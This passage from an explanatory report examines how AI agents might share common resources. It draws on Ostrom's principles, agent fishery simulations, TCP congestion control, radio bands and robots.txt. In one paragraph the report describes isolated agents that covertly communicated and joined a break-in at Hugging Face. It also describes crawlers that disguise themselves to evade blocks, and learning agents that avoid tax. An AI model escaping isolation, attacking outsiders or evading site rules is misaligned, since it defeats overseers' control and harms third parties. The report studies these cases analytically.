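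The last condition is shared norms. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents scattered across the open internet, each serving its own user, don't form a society without common rules or a way to settle disputes. A platform can supply the rules, and network machines can even have them built in, but a shared sense of what is fair is harder to supply.

Ruan argues that the main gap in Ostrom's list is its failure to address values. He compares the list with a grid of 16 functions based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every society must secure resources, pursue goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ostrom's principles cover eight of the functions but none of the four that concern values. Ruan thinks this made sense for her cases, because local communities already shared stable values. AI agents get their dispositions from the developer's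 training and the operator's instructions, and either can change overnight. If many operators switched to the same new model at once, the behaviour of a whole population could shift before anyone had revised its rules.

The underlying point of Ruan's preprint is sound, because Ostrom's principles describe how a community enforces restraint but don't explain why its members would value restraint. But the finding depends partly on the grid, since a list of eight principles will always leave gaps in a longer list of functions, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

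Agents can develop their own conventions, some of which may be unwelcome. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ostrom's principles would not have prevented this cooperation against an outsider, because they concern how the users of a resource treat each other.

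### From learned exclusion to talking fishers

The first experiments with software used agents that knew nothing about norms. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed 12 agents in a simple video game where they collected apples. The agents learned by trial and error, each rewarded only for its own apples. Apples grew back faster when more were left nearby, and a patch picked bare stayed bare until the game restarted. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

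At first the agents moved at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 games they picked so efficiently that they stripped the patches bare, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at first. From about game 1,500 the harvest recovered because the agents fired a beam at one another more often. This always kept some agents out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

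Rules like Ostrom's principles contributed little to this recovery. The agents made no agreements, and every hit made its target lose the same 25 steps. When only one agent had the beam, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested it sustainably alone. This resembles Hardin's private property, established by force. Inequality was also higher on maps where agents could easily keep others out.

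Language models also made it possible to test the effect of discussion. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents running on the same model share a lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

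Most of the 15 models failed, usually within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full year in 53.3 percent of runs. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 percent, which fits the human results. Survival also improved significantly when the researchers added a sentence asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) includes the wording of this sentence, which also gave the agents the sustainable limit. Some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate that limit rather than from the moral argument.

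Newer models do much better at the basic task. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a modified fishery. When fish were plentiful and the agents could talk but not make laws, 72.5 percent of runs reached the twelfth round with at least one agent still fishing. The 13 models in the main results of the 2024 study averaged about 13 percent across their three resources. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 2024 scores are clearly out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

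### Larger groups without rules

The GovSim agents knew one another and could talk, but agents that meet on a public server often can't do either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that many people's assistants use at once, where each assistant sees only the effects of the others' traffic.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either collective-minded or selfish. The same model then turned each strategy into a short program, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 without calling the model at every move. In each of 20 rounds, a program either cooperated or defected, with access only to the number that had cooperated in the previous round.

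In the game with a shared resource, an agent that extracts intensively takes twice as much as one that holds back, whatever the group size, but it depletes the stock less in a larger group. If everyone else holds back and the stock is full, one such agent cuts the next round's stock by about 16 percent in a group of four and by only 0.8 percent in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. They scored the results from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best.

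| Game | Score in groups of 4 | Score in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Using a common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

In the resource game, the share of users with collective-minded agents was 56 percent in the small groups and 19 percent in the large ones. According to *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), competition within a group tends to reward selfish members, while competition between groups often rewards groups that cooperate. Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their success leads other users to copy them, but a group of 64 almost always includes some selfish agents. Harré sees Ostrom's principles as rules that can change this balance by changing which behaviour is rewarded.

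The agents couldn't talk, identify a cheat or punish anyone, so the experiment shows what happens in a large group without any of Ostrom's principles. It also allowed only two actions per round and used small models running with little reasoning. The results for 64 agents are therefore not a forecast for real services.

### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm's experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, comes closest to a test of Ostrom's third principle. In an earlier variant of the fishery, described in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected leaders who could steer the discussion, but each agent still chose its own catch. Rehm's agents can pass binding laws. After each round of fishing, any of the five may propose a law in the form of a short computer program. A checker tests it on a copy of the game and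 shows the voters what it would do. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel someone.

The fish stock follows

Sₜ₊₁ = min(Cₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, Sₜ − Σrᵢₜ))

where Sₜ is the stock before round t, rᵢₜ is agent i's catch and C is the most the lake can hold. Each agent needs 7 units a round. It can draw on savings when its catch falls short, but once the savings run out, it leaves the game for good. Rehm calls a run intact if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group expelled someone along the way.

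He tested two models from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. He ran each model five times in each condition.

| Condition | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needs of five agents | Intact runs without laws | Intact runs with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
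| Scarcity | Falls to 65 | 32.5 at the end | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severe scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, laws raised the number of intact runs from 21 to 30 out of 40. Taken alone, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large difference by chance, and after correction for this the difference was not significant (p = 0.211). The result is encouraging but weak evidence for self-rule.

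Under severe scarcity, the lake can eventually feed four agents but not five. Across all conditions, laws that visibly named a member for exile made up 16.9 percent of the agents' proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35.4 percent of proposed catch limits. Many of the exile laws were also harsher than necessary. Of the 118 proposed under severe scarcity, 91 would have expelled at least two members at once.

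Rehm then took one law from a run and varied its details. When the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, 8.3 percent of votes were in favour. When the same law would expel someone only in a later crisis, 54.7 percent were. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so a failure to notice it doesn't fully explain the result. Human communities also find it easier to agree on rules for a drought before it comes, when nobody knows whose field will go dry. With agents, however, the person who designs the ballot could use this effect to pass laws they would otherwise reject.

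Exile in this game isn't a graduated sanction, because the expelled agent need not have broken any rule. But the agents did respond to the idea of fair procedure. When Rehm told voters that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the expelled agent would not survive reduced approval by only 10 points.

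Under severe scarcity, two changes each raised the share of intact runs from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. One was a treasury of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law. This was enough to cover the final shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Most groups still failed, because they fished too much or didn't distribute the treasury in time. Of the 11 groups that succeeded, ten kept all five members.

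The other change let the models reason at length before acting. They proposed and passed more exile laws, and all 11 successful groups had shrunk. The same headline figure therefore covers very different outcomes. Extended reasoning may not help elsewhere, either. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. A model that reasons well can work out how to profit from other agents' restraint as well as how to save a fishery.

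Another of Rehm's tests supports Ruan's concern about values. Under severe scarcity, 91 percent of agents voted for their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest. An operator could add either sentence to its agent's instructions, and the other members might not know.

### From five agents to thousands

The simulated fishery already meets most of the conditions that Ostrom's principles assume. Membership is closed, everyone can see who caught what, and all five agents need the lake for the whole game. Failures under these conditions are therefore more informative than successes. If five agents that know one another can't agree on how to share a shortage, a thousand strangers are unlikely to manage it with the same kind of vote. But if the five succeed, their rules might still fail when new agents keep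 arriving.

Piatti and colleagues ran the smallest version of that test. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen the earlier discussions and whose only goal was its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch and then cut back after the others talked to it. An open service would face many newcomers at once, and some might never talk to the other agents.

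*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish. Operators on the web are far less equal, and a few large ones could ignore a vote won by a thousand small ones.

The number of agents may not be the main obstacle. Some of Ostrom's irrigation systems served thousands of farmers, who dealt mostly with neighbours on their own canal and elected representatives to deal with the higher levels. According to Zhou and Ianchenko, the Linux kernel has 6,773 contributors a year. Contributors send their changes to the maintainer of one part of the system, and only changes the maintainers accept reach Linus Torvalds, who makes the final selection. Both arrangements divide many people into groups small enough for members to know who is responsible for what.

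Agents could be organised in the same way if their operators were the members. A few dozen companies that crawl the web would form a group no larger than many fishing villages, however many copies of their agents they ran. A million households with one assistant each would need a representative, perhaps the firm that supplies the assistant, but the firm's interests might differ from those of the households.

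None of these experiments gives a large, changing population the power to make and enforce rules. Willis and colleagues study large populations without institutions, while Rehm tests institutions with only five agents. Törnberg proposes filling this gap by running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Such a test would cost far less with software than with villages. Its results would be useful to an operator on the open web only if participants could leave, return under new names and bring in more copies.

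## What do internet traffic and shared radio bands show?

Ordinary machines have shared crowded resources under common rules for decades, in far larger numbers than in any experiment with AI agents. Computers send data more slowly when an internet link fills up, Wi-Fi devices wait for each other before they transmit, and many crawlers avoid pages that site owners ask them not to visit. Designers built this restraint into the machines, which don't vote or bargain. The restraint has lasted well on internet links, fairly well on shared radio bands and poorly among crawlers.

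### The collapse of 1986

The internet carries data in packets. If packets reach a link faster than it can forward them, they wait in a buffer, and when the buffer is full, the link drops the rest. Under TCP, the protocol that most internet programs have relied on, the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender resends any that go unacknowledged for too long.

In October 1986 this procedure broke down between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, and the data rate fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40 (Jacobson 1988, *Congestion Avoidance and Control*). Packets arrive late when a network is busy, and senders at the time treated many late packets as lost. They sent duplicates, which delayed other packets and led to more duplicates. On one test connection, Jacobson found that resending wasted 65 percent of the available bandwidth and that one stretch of data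 was sent five times. In a revised version from November 1988, Jacobson and Karels blamed much of the trouble on how programmers had implemented the protocols, not on the protocols themselves.

Jacobson and Karels improved the timers that determine when a packet counts as lost, and made each sender start with a single packet and build up from there. Their best-known rule limits how many packets a sender may have in transit at once. The sender raises this limit by about one packet per round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return, and halves it when a packet is lost. Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

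The rule needs no new equipment because a lost packet almost always means congestion. On most paths, less than 1 percent of packets are lost to damage in transit. A sender has to keep raising its rate because it gets no signal when another sender leaves and frees capacity. Jacobson warned against raising the rate by a percentage each time, because networks overload easily and their queues clear slowly.

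### Why two senders end up equal

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explained why this rule leads to equal shares. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip. Sender A starts with 70 and sender B with 10. Each adds one packet per round trip, and both halve their rate when the total reaches 100.

| Moment | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
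| Start | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| After 10 round trips, link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| After 25 more, link full | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| After 25 more, link full | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
| After 25 more, link full | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap. Chiu and Jain measure fairness with the index

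(x₁ + x₂)² / (2 × (x₁² + x₂²))

where x₁ and x₂ are the two rates. The index is 1 when the rates are equal and 0.5 when one sender has everything. In the example it rises from 0.74 when the link first fills to 0.92, 0.98 and 0.99.

Other rules can use the link fully without making the shares equal. If A and B each cut their rate by 10 packets after a loss, they would go from 80 and 20 back to 70 and 10 and repeat the cycle forever. If they multiplied their rates both to raise and to cut them, A's rate would always be the same multiple of B's.

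Chiu and Jain assume that all senders receive the same signal and react at the same moment. They warn that convergence is no longer certain when signal delays differ greatly between senders. The table's figures also depend on both senders obeying. If A ignored the losses, its rate would keep growing while B repeatedly halved its own, and A would end up with almost the whole link.

### Congestion as a price

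The same kind of rule can work like a charge on congestion. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed general versions of it for large networks. Suppose crowded links mark some of the packets that pass through them, and let p be the number of marks per packet. A sender with rate x adjusts it according to

change in x = κ × (w − p·x)

where κ sets how quickly the sender reacts and w is a weight that it chooses. The rate stops changing when p·x = w, so x = w/p.

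If each mark costs 1 cent, then w is what the sender is willing to pay per second and p is the price of sending a packet. If a link can carry 100 packets a second, and one sender is willing to pay 3 cents a second and another 1 cent, the price settles at 0.04 cents a packet. The first sender then sends 75 packets a second and the other sends 25.

Kelly and colleagues proved that rates adjusted in this way settle at the point that is best for the network as a whole when each sender's needs get the weight that sender chose. Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, adds that if senders choose their weights to get the most value after paying, the result maximises the total value of all traffic minus the cost of congestion. The network thus computes Pigou's charge. Each link's price equals the cost of one more packet there, and a sender pays the sum of the prices along its route, without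 anyone having to know what a transfer is worth to anyone else.

The proof assumes that no sender considers its own effect on the price, which is reasonable when there are many senders. Key points out in *Resource Pricing for Differentiated Services* that senders also need a reason to react to the price. A sender that ignores the marks drives the price up for the others.

TCP as Jacobson designed it charges no money, but its senders behave as if they were paying. Key derives their rate as

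x = (1/T) × √(2/p)

where T is the round-trip time and p is now the chance that a packet gets lost or marked. A sender would choose the same rate if it paid p per packet and valued a rate of x at K − 2/(T²x), where K is any constant. When losses become four times as frequent, the sender halves its rate. When the receiver is twice as far away in round-trip time, the sender also gets half the rate, which has nothing to do with how much it needs the capacity.

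### Why senders held back

An individual user could have gained by ignoring losses, but few users had a practical way to do it. The rule is built into the operating system, and most people have never heard of the setting they would need to change. Jacobson and Karels put the rule into Berkeley Unix, whose networking code other companies copied. In 1989 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes internet standards, required it for computers that use TCP.

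The decision therefore lay with a few operating-system makers, whose incentives differed from a user's. A maker with millions of machines on the same links would slow down its own customers if it shipped a greedy version. In the shared-service example, such a maker counts as one large sender. The people who caused the 1986 collapse had also suffered from it, so engineers did not need to persuade them that there was a problem.

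### Parallel connections and newer algorithms

TCP gives each connection an equal share, and a user can open as many connections as she likes. If A opens four connections on the link in the table and B opens one, A gets about 80 packets per round trip and B gets about 20, even though every connection follows the rule exactly.

In his 2007 polemic *Flow Rate Fairness*, Briscoe compares this to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. He points to file-sharing programs that ran more connections for longer. Three pairs of computers could also relay parts of one another's data and turn three connections across a crowded link into nine. A router in the middle of the network can't identify which connections belong to the same person, so it can't correct for this.

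Briscoe would hold people and companies responsible for the congestion they cause, measured as the amount of their data that the network drops or marks. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry 450. The excess is 50 of the 500 kilobits sent each second, or 10 percent. After half a second, the first user has caused 10 kilobits of congestion and the second 15. Splitting the traffic over a hundred connections would not change either figure. An internet provider could include a monthly congestion allowance in a flat subscription and slow down customers who exceed it, so nobody would face an unpredictable bill.

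Internet providers have not generally adopted this scheme. Some engineers defended rough equality between connections as a sensible aim for ordinary traffic, partly because it needs no accounting. But Briscoe was right about the incentive. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, tested popular internet services against one another and found that the file service Mega could leave its competitors with as little as 16 percent of their fair share, partly because it used parallel connections.

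New algorithms are a second source of strain. Many senders now use Cubic, which still slows down when a packet is lost. In 2016 Google released BBR, which Jacobson helped design. BBR estimates the round-trip time and how fast the slowest link on the route can carry data, then sends at about that rate. When the first version shared a link with Cubic, it could take much more than an equal share of the capacity. Google revised it after researchers and the press criticised it.

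The measured bandwidth share of the third version, BBRv3, varies with network conditions. According to *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), BBRv3 gets close to its fair share when competing with a single older-style connection if buffers are small, and less if they are large. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, tested it with congestion marking switched on and found that one BBRv3 connection competing with five Cubic connections could take about 99 percent of the bandwidth or more, compared with an equal share of 17 percent.

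BBRv3 can also get the smaller share of a link. *2BRobust* (2026) tested it on virtual machines that were short of processor time. Even after the researchers patched BBRv3 to cope better, a competing Cubic connection took 60 to 75 percent of the link.

An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. YouTube uses BBR, but it was one of the least disruptive services that Philip and colleagues tested. Finding harmful combinations takes many experiments, though the search program in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed 300 to find cases about as bad as those from a sweep of 3,500. These results come mostly from test beds and don't show how often an ordinary user loses out. None of them describes a return to the congestion collapse of 1986, because the newer algorithms still limit how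 much they send, even when they divide the link unequally.

### Radio bands without licences

Most radio spectrum belongs to licence holders such as broadcasters and mobile operators. In 1985 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened several bands to a new class of devices that needed no licence. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth later developed in one of them, around 2.4 gigahertz. Anyone may use an approved device there but has no right to protection from interference.

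The main legal restraint is a power limit, generally 1 watt for a Wi-Fi transmitter in that band in the United States. Low power makes the shared resource local, so a router in one house competes with the neighbours' routers but not with those across town. Manufacturers must have a device tested and certified before selling it.

Wi-Fi devices also listen before they transmit. If the channel is busy, a device waits until the channel is free and then for a random number of short time slots, so that two waiting devices are unlikely to start together. After a collision, it picks the random number from a wider range. This procedure comes from an industry standard, which manufacturers follow because their devices have to work with everyone else's. US law does not require it in the main Wi-Fi bands.

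In the 1990s the engineer Jon Peha and his colleague Durga Satapathy argued that shared radio bands encourage greedy design. A designer can improve a device's performance by making it transmit for longer, or more often, than it needs to, while most of the harm falls on other devices. If competitors do the same, every device performs worse.

In a simplified contest for one turn on the channel, two devices each pick a random waiting time, and the one with the shorter wait transmits. An honest device picks from 0 to 15 slots and a greedy one from 0 to 3. The table gives the first device's chance of winning the turn.

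| First device | Against an honest device | Against a greedy device |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 47% | 9% |
| Greedy | 84% | 38% |

A device does better by being greedy, whatever the other device does. But when both are greedy, each wins less often than when both are honest, because they pick the same slot and collide a quarter of the time instead of a sixteenth. Satapathy and Peha proposed changing the etiquette so that a device has to wait longer after a long transmission, which penalizes greedy devices.

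Wi-Fi has mostly avoided this outcome. A few companies make most of the chips, and they build the waiting rule into them. Restraint is weaker where users can change the software. In 2016 the router maker TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case over routers whose users could exceed the power limit by changing the country setting. The FCC has also fined wireless internet companies whose equipment interfered with airport weather radar, in some cases because they had turned off the function that detects radar and moves to another channel.

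The hardest dispute began around 2014, when mobile companies wanted to use the Wi-Fi bands for their 4G networks. One version of the technology, LTE-U, measured how busy the channel was and then switched on and off in a regular cycle, without waiting for a turn each time. Wi-Fi could use the off periods. Supporters said that LTE-U could disrupt a Wi-Fi network less than another Wi-Fi network would. Wi-Fi companies replied that LTE-U operators could choose the length of the cycle, and that a transmitter that switches on without listening would interrupt transmissions already under way.

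Europe and Japan required listening, so the mobile industry also developed LAA, a version that listens. In the United States, the two sides agreed on a set of coexistence tests in 2016, and the FCC approved the first LTE-U equipment in early 2017. Wi-Fi devices normally give way to other Wi-Fi signals at a hundredth of the strength at which they give way to other kinds of signal, so even with the listening rule, the two sides argued about how faint a signal should count as a busy channel.

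### A request to crawlers

Robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that all crawlers, or particular named ones, should not visit. The programmer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, after a badly written crawler overloaded his server. The IETF published it as a formal standard in 2022, with a warning that its rules do not control access.

The arrangement worked well enough while the main crawlers belonged to search engines. Sites wanted visitors from search engines, and search engines wanted the sites' pages, so both had something to lose. An AI company that answers users directly sends few visitors back to sites, so a site owner who asks it to stop crawling has little leverage.

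Evidence on whether bots obey robots.txt is patchy. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the file on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in late 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from such findings, but such counts can also be too low because they miss bots that pass as people.

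Disguise is common enough to have led to a lawsuit. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, writes that even companies such as Anthropic and Perplexity have reportedly renamed their crawlers after sites blocked the old names. Amazon has sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser, which can act as an agent, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of something similar. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files barred all bots, but Perplexity could still answer detailed questions about them. According to Cloudflare, some of the requests came from an undeclared crawler posing as Chrome. Perplexity said Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

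It is also unclear whether robots.txt applies to agents. Perplexity says its tool for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignores the file, and OpenAI has said that the rules may not apply to such requests. There is some case for exempting them, since a person with a browser doesn't consult the file either, but an agent may open hundreds of pages to answer a single question, whereas a person opens them one at a time.

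The law offers site owners limited help. Srinivasan explains that the US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* made liability for computer intrusion depend on whether someone got past an access barrier, and that robots.txt is only a request. She proposes requiring bots to prove their identity cryptographically, which would let sites set up such a barrier.

### What lasted, and what agents change

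Measured against Ostrom's principles, all three arrangements look incomplete.

| | Congestion control | Unlicensed radio | Robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Any connected computer | Anyone with a certified device | Any crawler |
| Who makes the rules | Engineers in open standards groups | Regulators set limits, and industry groups write standards | Each site's owner |
| Who monitors | Mostly researchers | Laboratories before sale, and regulators after complaints | The site's owner, from server logs |
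| What happens to a cheat | Usually nothing, apart from bad publicity | Loss of certification or a fine | Blocking, or sometimes a lawsuit |

Congestion control has lasted since 1988 without two of the features in Ostrom's principles, a membership boundary and graduated sanctions. Those principles describe how a community keeps people to a rule they are tempted to break every day. Ordinary computer users never faced that temptation, because congestion control was built into their operating systems. Only the small group that wrote the software had to cooperate, and its members met at standards meetings and could test one another's work. Robots.txt has no comparable group, since anyone can write a crawler in an afternoon that doesn't read the file.

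A small number of developers train the leading models and supply much of the software around them, so a common default could spread through that software as Jacobson's rule spread through Unix. For example, when a server replies with code 429, "Too Many Requests", the software could wait before trying again and double the wait after each refusal. But an operator's instructions can work against such a default. One operator might tell its agent to be considerate, while another might tell the same model to keep trying until it gets a table. In Rehm's simulated fishery, a single added sentence could change how most agents voted.

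The restraint would be more durable in code that neither the prompt nor the agent can change, such as the program the agent uses to reach the web. TCP's restraint is in roughly the same position relative to an email program. An operator could still avoid the restraint by writing a different access program, as could an agent that is free to write and run code.

Certification has the same problem. A laboratory can measure one router's transmit power and expect the next million to match, provided users can't change the setting, but a test of an AI model covers only the prompts the testers tried. Certifying the access program would be more informative, because testers could check that it limits requests whatever the agent asks for. Websites would then need a way to recognise certified programs and reject others.

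The faults are also less visible to those who cause them. Congestion control already slows an agent's packets when a link is full. But a database query can fit in a single packet and occupy a server for a minute without causing any packet loss to signal the harm. The website's staff and other users notice the overload, while the agent's operator may see only a slow reply. Google revised BBR after outsiders measured its effects and published results that named it. Website owners could put the same pressure on operators and developers of agents only if they could tell whose agents had sent the requests.

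## Can taxes and incentives be learned by machine?

Jacobson and Karels worked out by hand how sharply a sender should slow down after a lost packet. A computer can also search for such rules by trying many on simulated agents and keeping the ones that work best. An incentive designer is a learning system that sets taxes or rewards for other learning agents. A host that used one might not have to estimate the marginal external cost, but most of the evidence comes from small games in which the designer has far more information than a real host could have.

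### Two learners at once

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that bring more reward. Each agent i learns a policy πᵢ, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its reward after tax. The designer learns a tax τ that maximises a social objective W, such as the total reward of all agents. It solves

max over τ of E[Σₜ γᵗ × Wₜ], given that each πᵢ maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ × (rᵢₜ − τᵢₜ)]

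where rᵢₜ is agent i's reward at time t, τᵢₜ is the tax it pays then, E is the expected value, and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later amounts count for less. The agents' problem sits inside the designer's, because a tax is only as good as the behaviour that agents learn under it.

Learning is unstable when the designer and the agents learn at the same time. Suppose the senders in the shared-service example respond to a charge one day late. The host charges nothing on Sunday, 5 cents on Monday and 1 cent on Tuesday. On Monday it still sees 1,000 requests a second and a total gain of zero. On Tuesday, when the senders have adjusted to Monday's charge, it sees 500 requests a second and a gain of 2,500 cents. A designer learning from these figures would conclude that 5 cents is useless and 1 cent is ideal. The agents have the same problem, because what they learned under Monday's charge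 no longer fits on Tuesday.

The simplest remedy is to keep each tax in place until the agents have adjusted. A curriculum, which introduces difficulties one at a time, also helps. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) phased in the cost of working first and taxes later, because agents that lose money from the start may stop experimenting. They then exposed the agents to highly random tax rates, so that the agents could respond sensibly to almost any tax before the designer began to learn.

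A more mathematical approach is to calculate how an incentive changes what the agents learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, did this with the chain rule from calculus. Let η be the size of the incentive, θ the settings of the recipient's policy after its next learning step, and J the objective of whoever sets the incentive. Then

dJ/dη = (dθ/dη) × (dJ/dθ)

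Suppose the shared service receives 900 requests a second, and raising the charge by one cent makes the senders cut 20 requests a second at their next learning step. Each request cut raises the total gain by about 8 cents, so the calculation credits the extra cent with about 160 cents a second, even though the gain appears only after the senders have learned. The method requires a model of how the agents learn, which a host on the open web would have to guess.

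### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues tested their designer on income tax, which redistributes money and does not correct an externality. But their work showed that a designer and its taxpayers can learn together.

The main simulation is a small economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and earn coins by building houses. They differ in how much they earn from a house, so the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell. Each game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the designer sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The same rates apply to every agent, and the designer divides the revenue equally among them.

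The standard of comparison was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on the next coin of income at

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

where G is the weight that society gives to people with incomes above that level, a describes how quickly high incomes thin out, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's income responds to the share of it they keep. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity in their economy by a typical regression, they got about 0.87, but the formula gave the best results when they assumed about 3. With G at 0.5 and a at 2, those two values produce tax rates of 22 and 8 percent.

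Much of this mismatch arises because the agents affect one another. When the tax on the best builder rises, that agent buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest gatherers earn less, even though their own tax rate hasn't changed. Saez's formula assumes that people's responses are independent. In a simpler one-step economy where that assumption held, the designer's taxes nearly matched the formula's.

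In Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues scored taxes by multiplying equality by productivity. A tax that raised equality by 20 percent and cut production by 10 percent would raise the score by 8 percent. The learned tax beat the tax from Saez's formula by more than 12 percent with four agents and by 8.6 percent with ten. This was a demanding comparison because the researchers used the elasticity at which Saez's formula performed best. On an objective that gives more weight to agents with low incomes, the learned tax's advantage was over 8 percent with four agents but only 2 percent with ten.

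The agents also learned to avoid tax. With four agents, the designer charged its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates just above and below. High earners responded by concentrating their income in some years. If the tax were 50 percent on the first 100 coins and 10 percent on the rest, for example, an agent that earned 100 coins in each of two years would pay 100 in total, but one that earned all 200 in one year would pay 60. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating income doesn't reduce the tax. The learned tax still scored best despite this avoidance.

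They described their results as a first step that was not ready for real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse using its learned policies in real policymaking.

### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially trained agents with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model played 100 workers, each with a skill level drawn from US census data and a written persona, such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. It also played the tax planner. The program put the best past tax schedules and their results into the planner's prompt and asked it to adjust each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The model's underlying settings stayed the same throughout.

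Their tests show how much patience matters. The table gives the social welfare the planner reached, as a share of the best possible.

| Steps between tax changes | Welfare reached |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, which explains why waiting longer than 128 steps brought no further improvement. Removing the prompt's instruction to return to schedules that had worked well lowered the planner's result from 84.9 percent to 63.0 percent.

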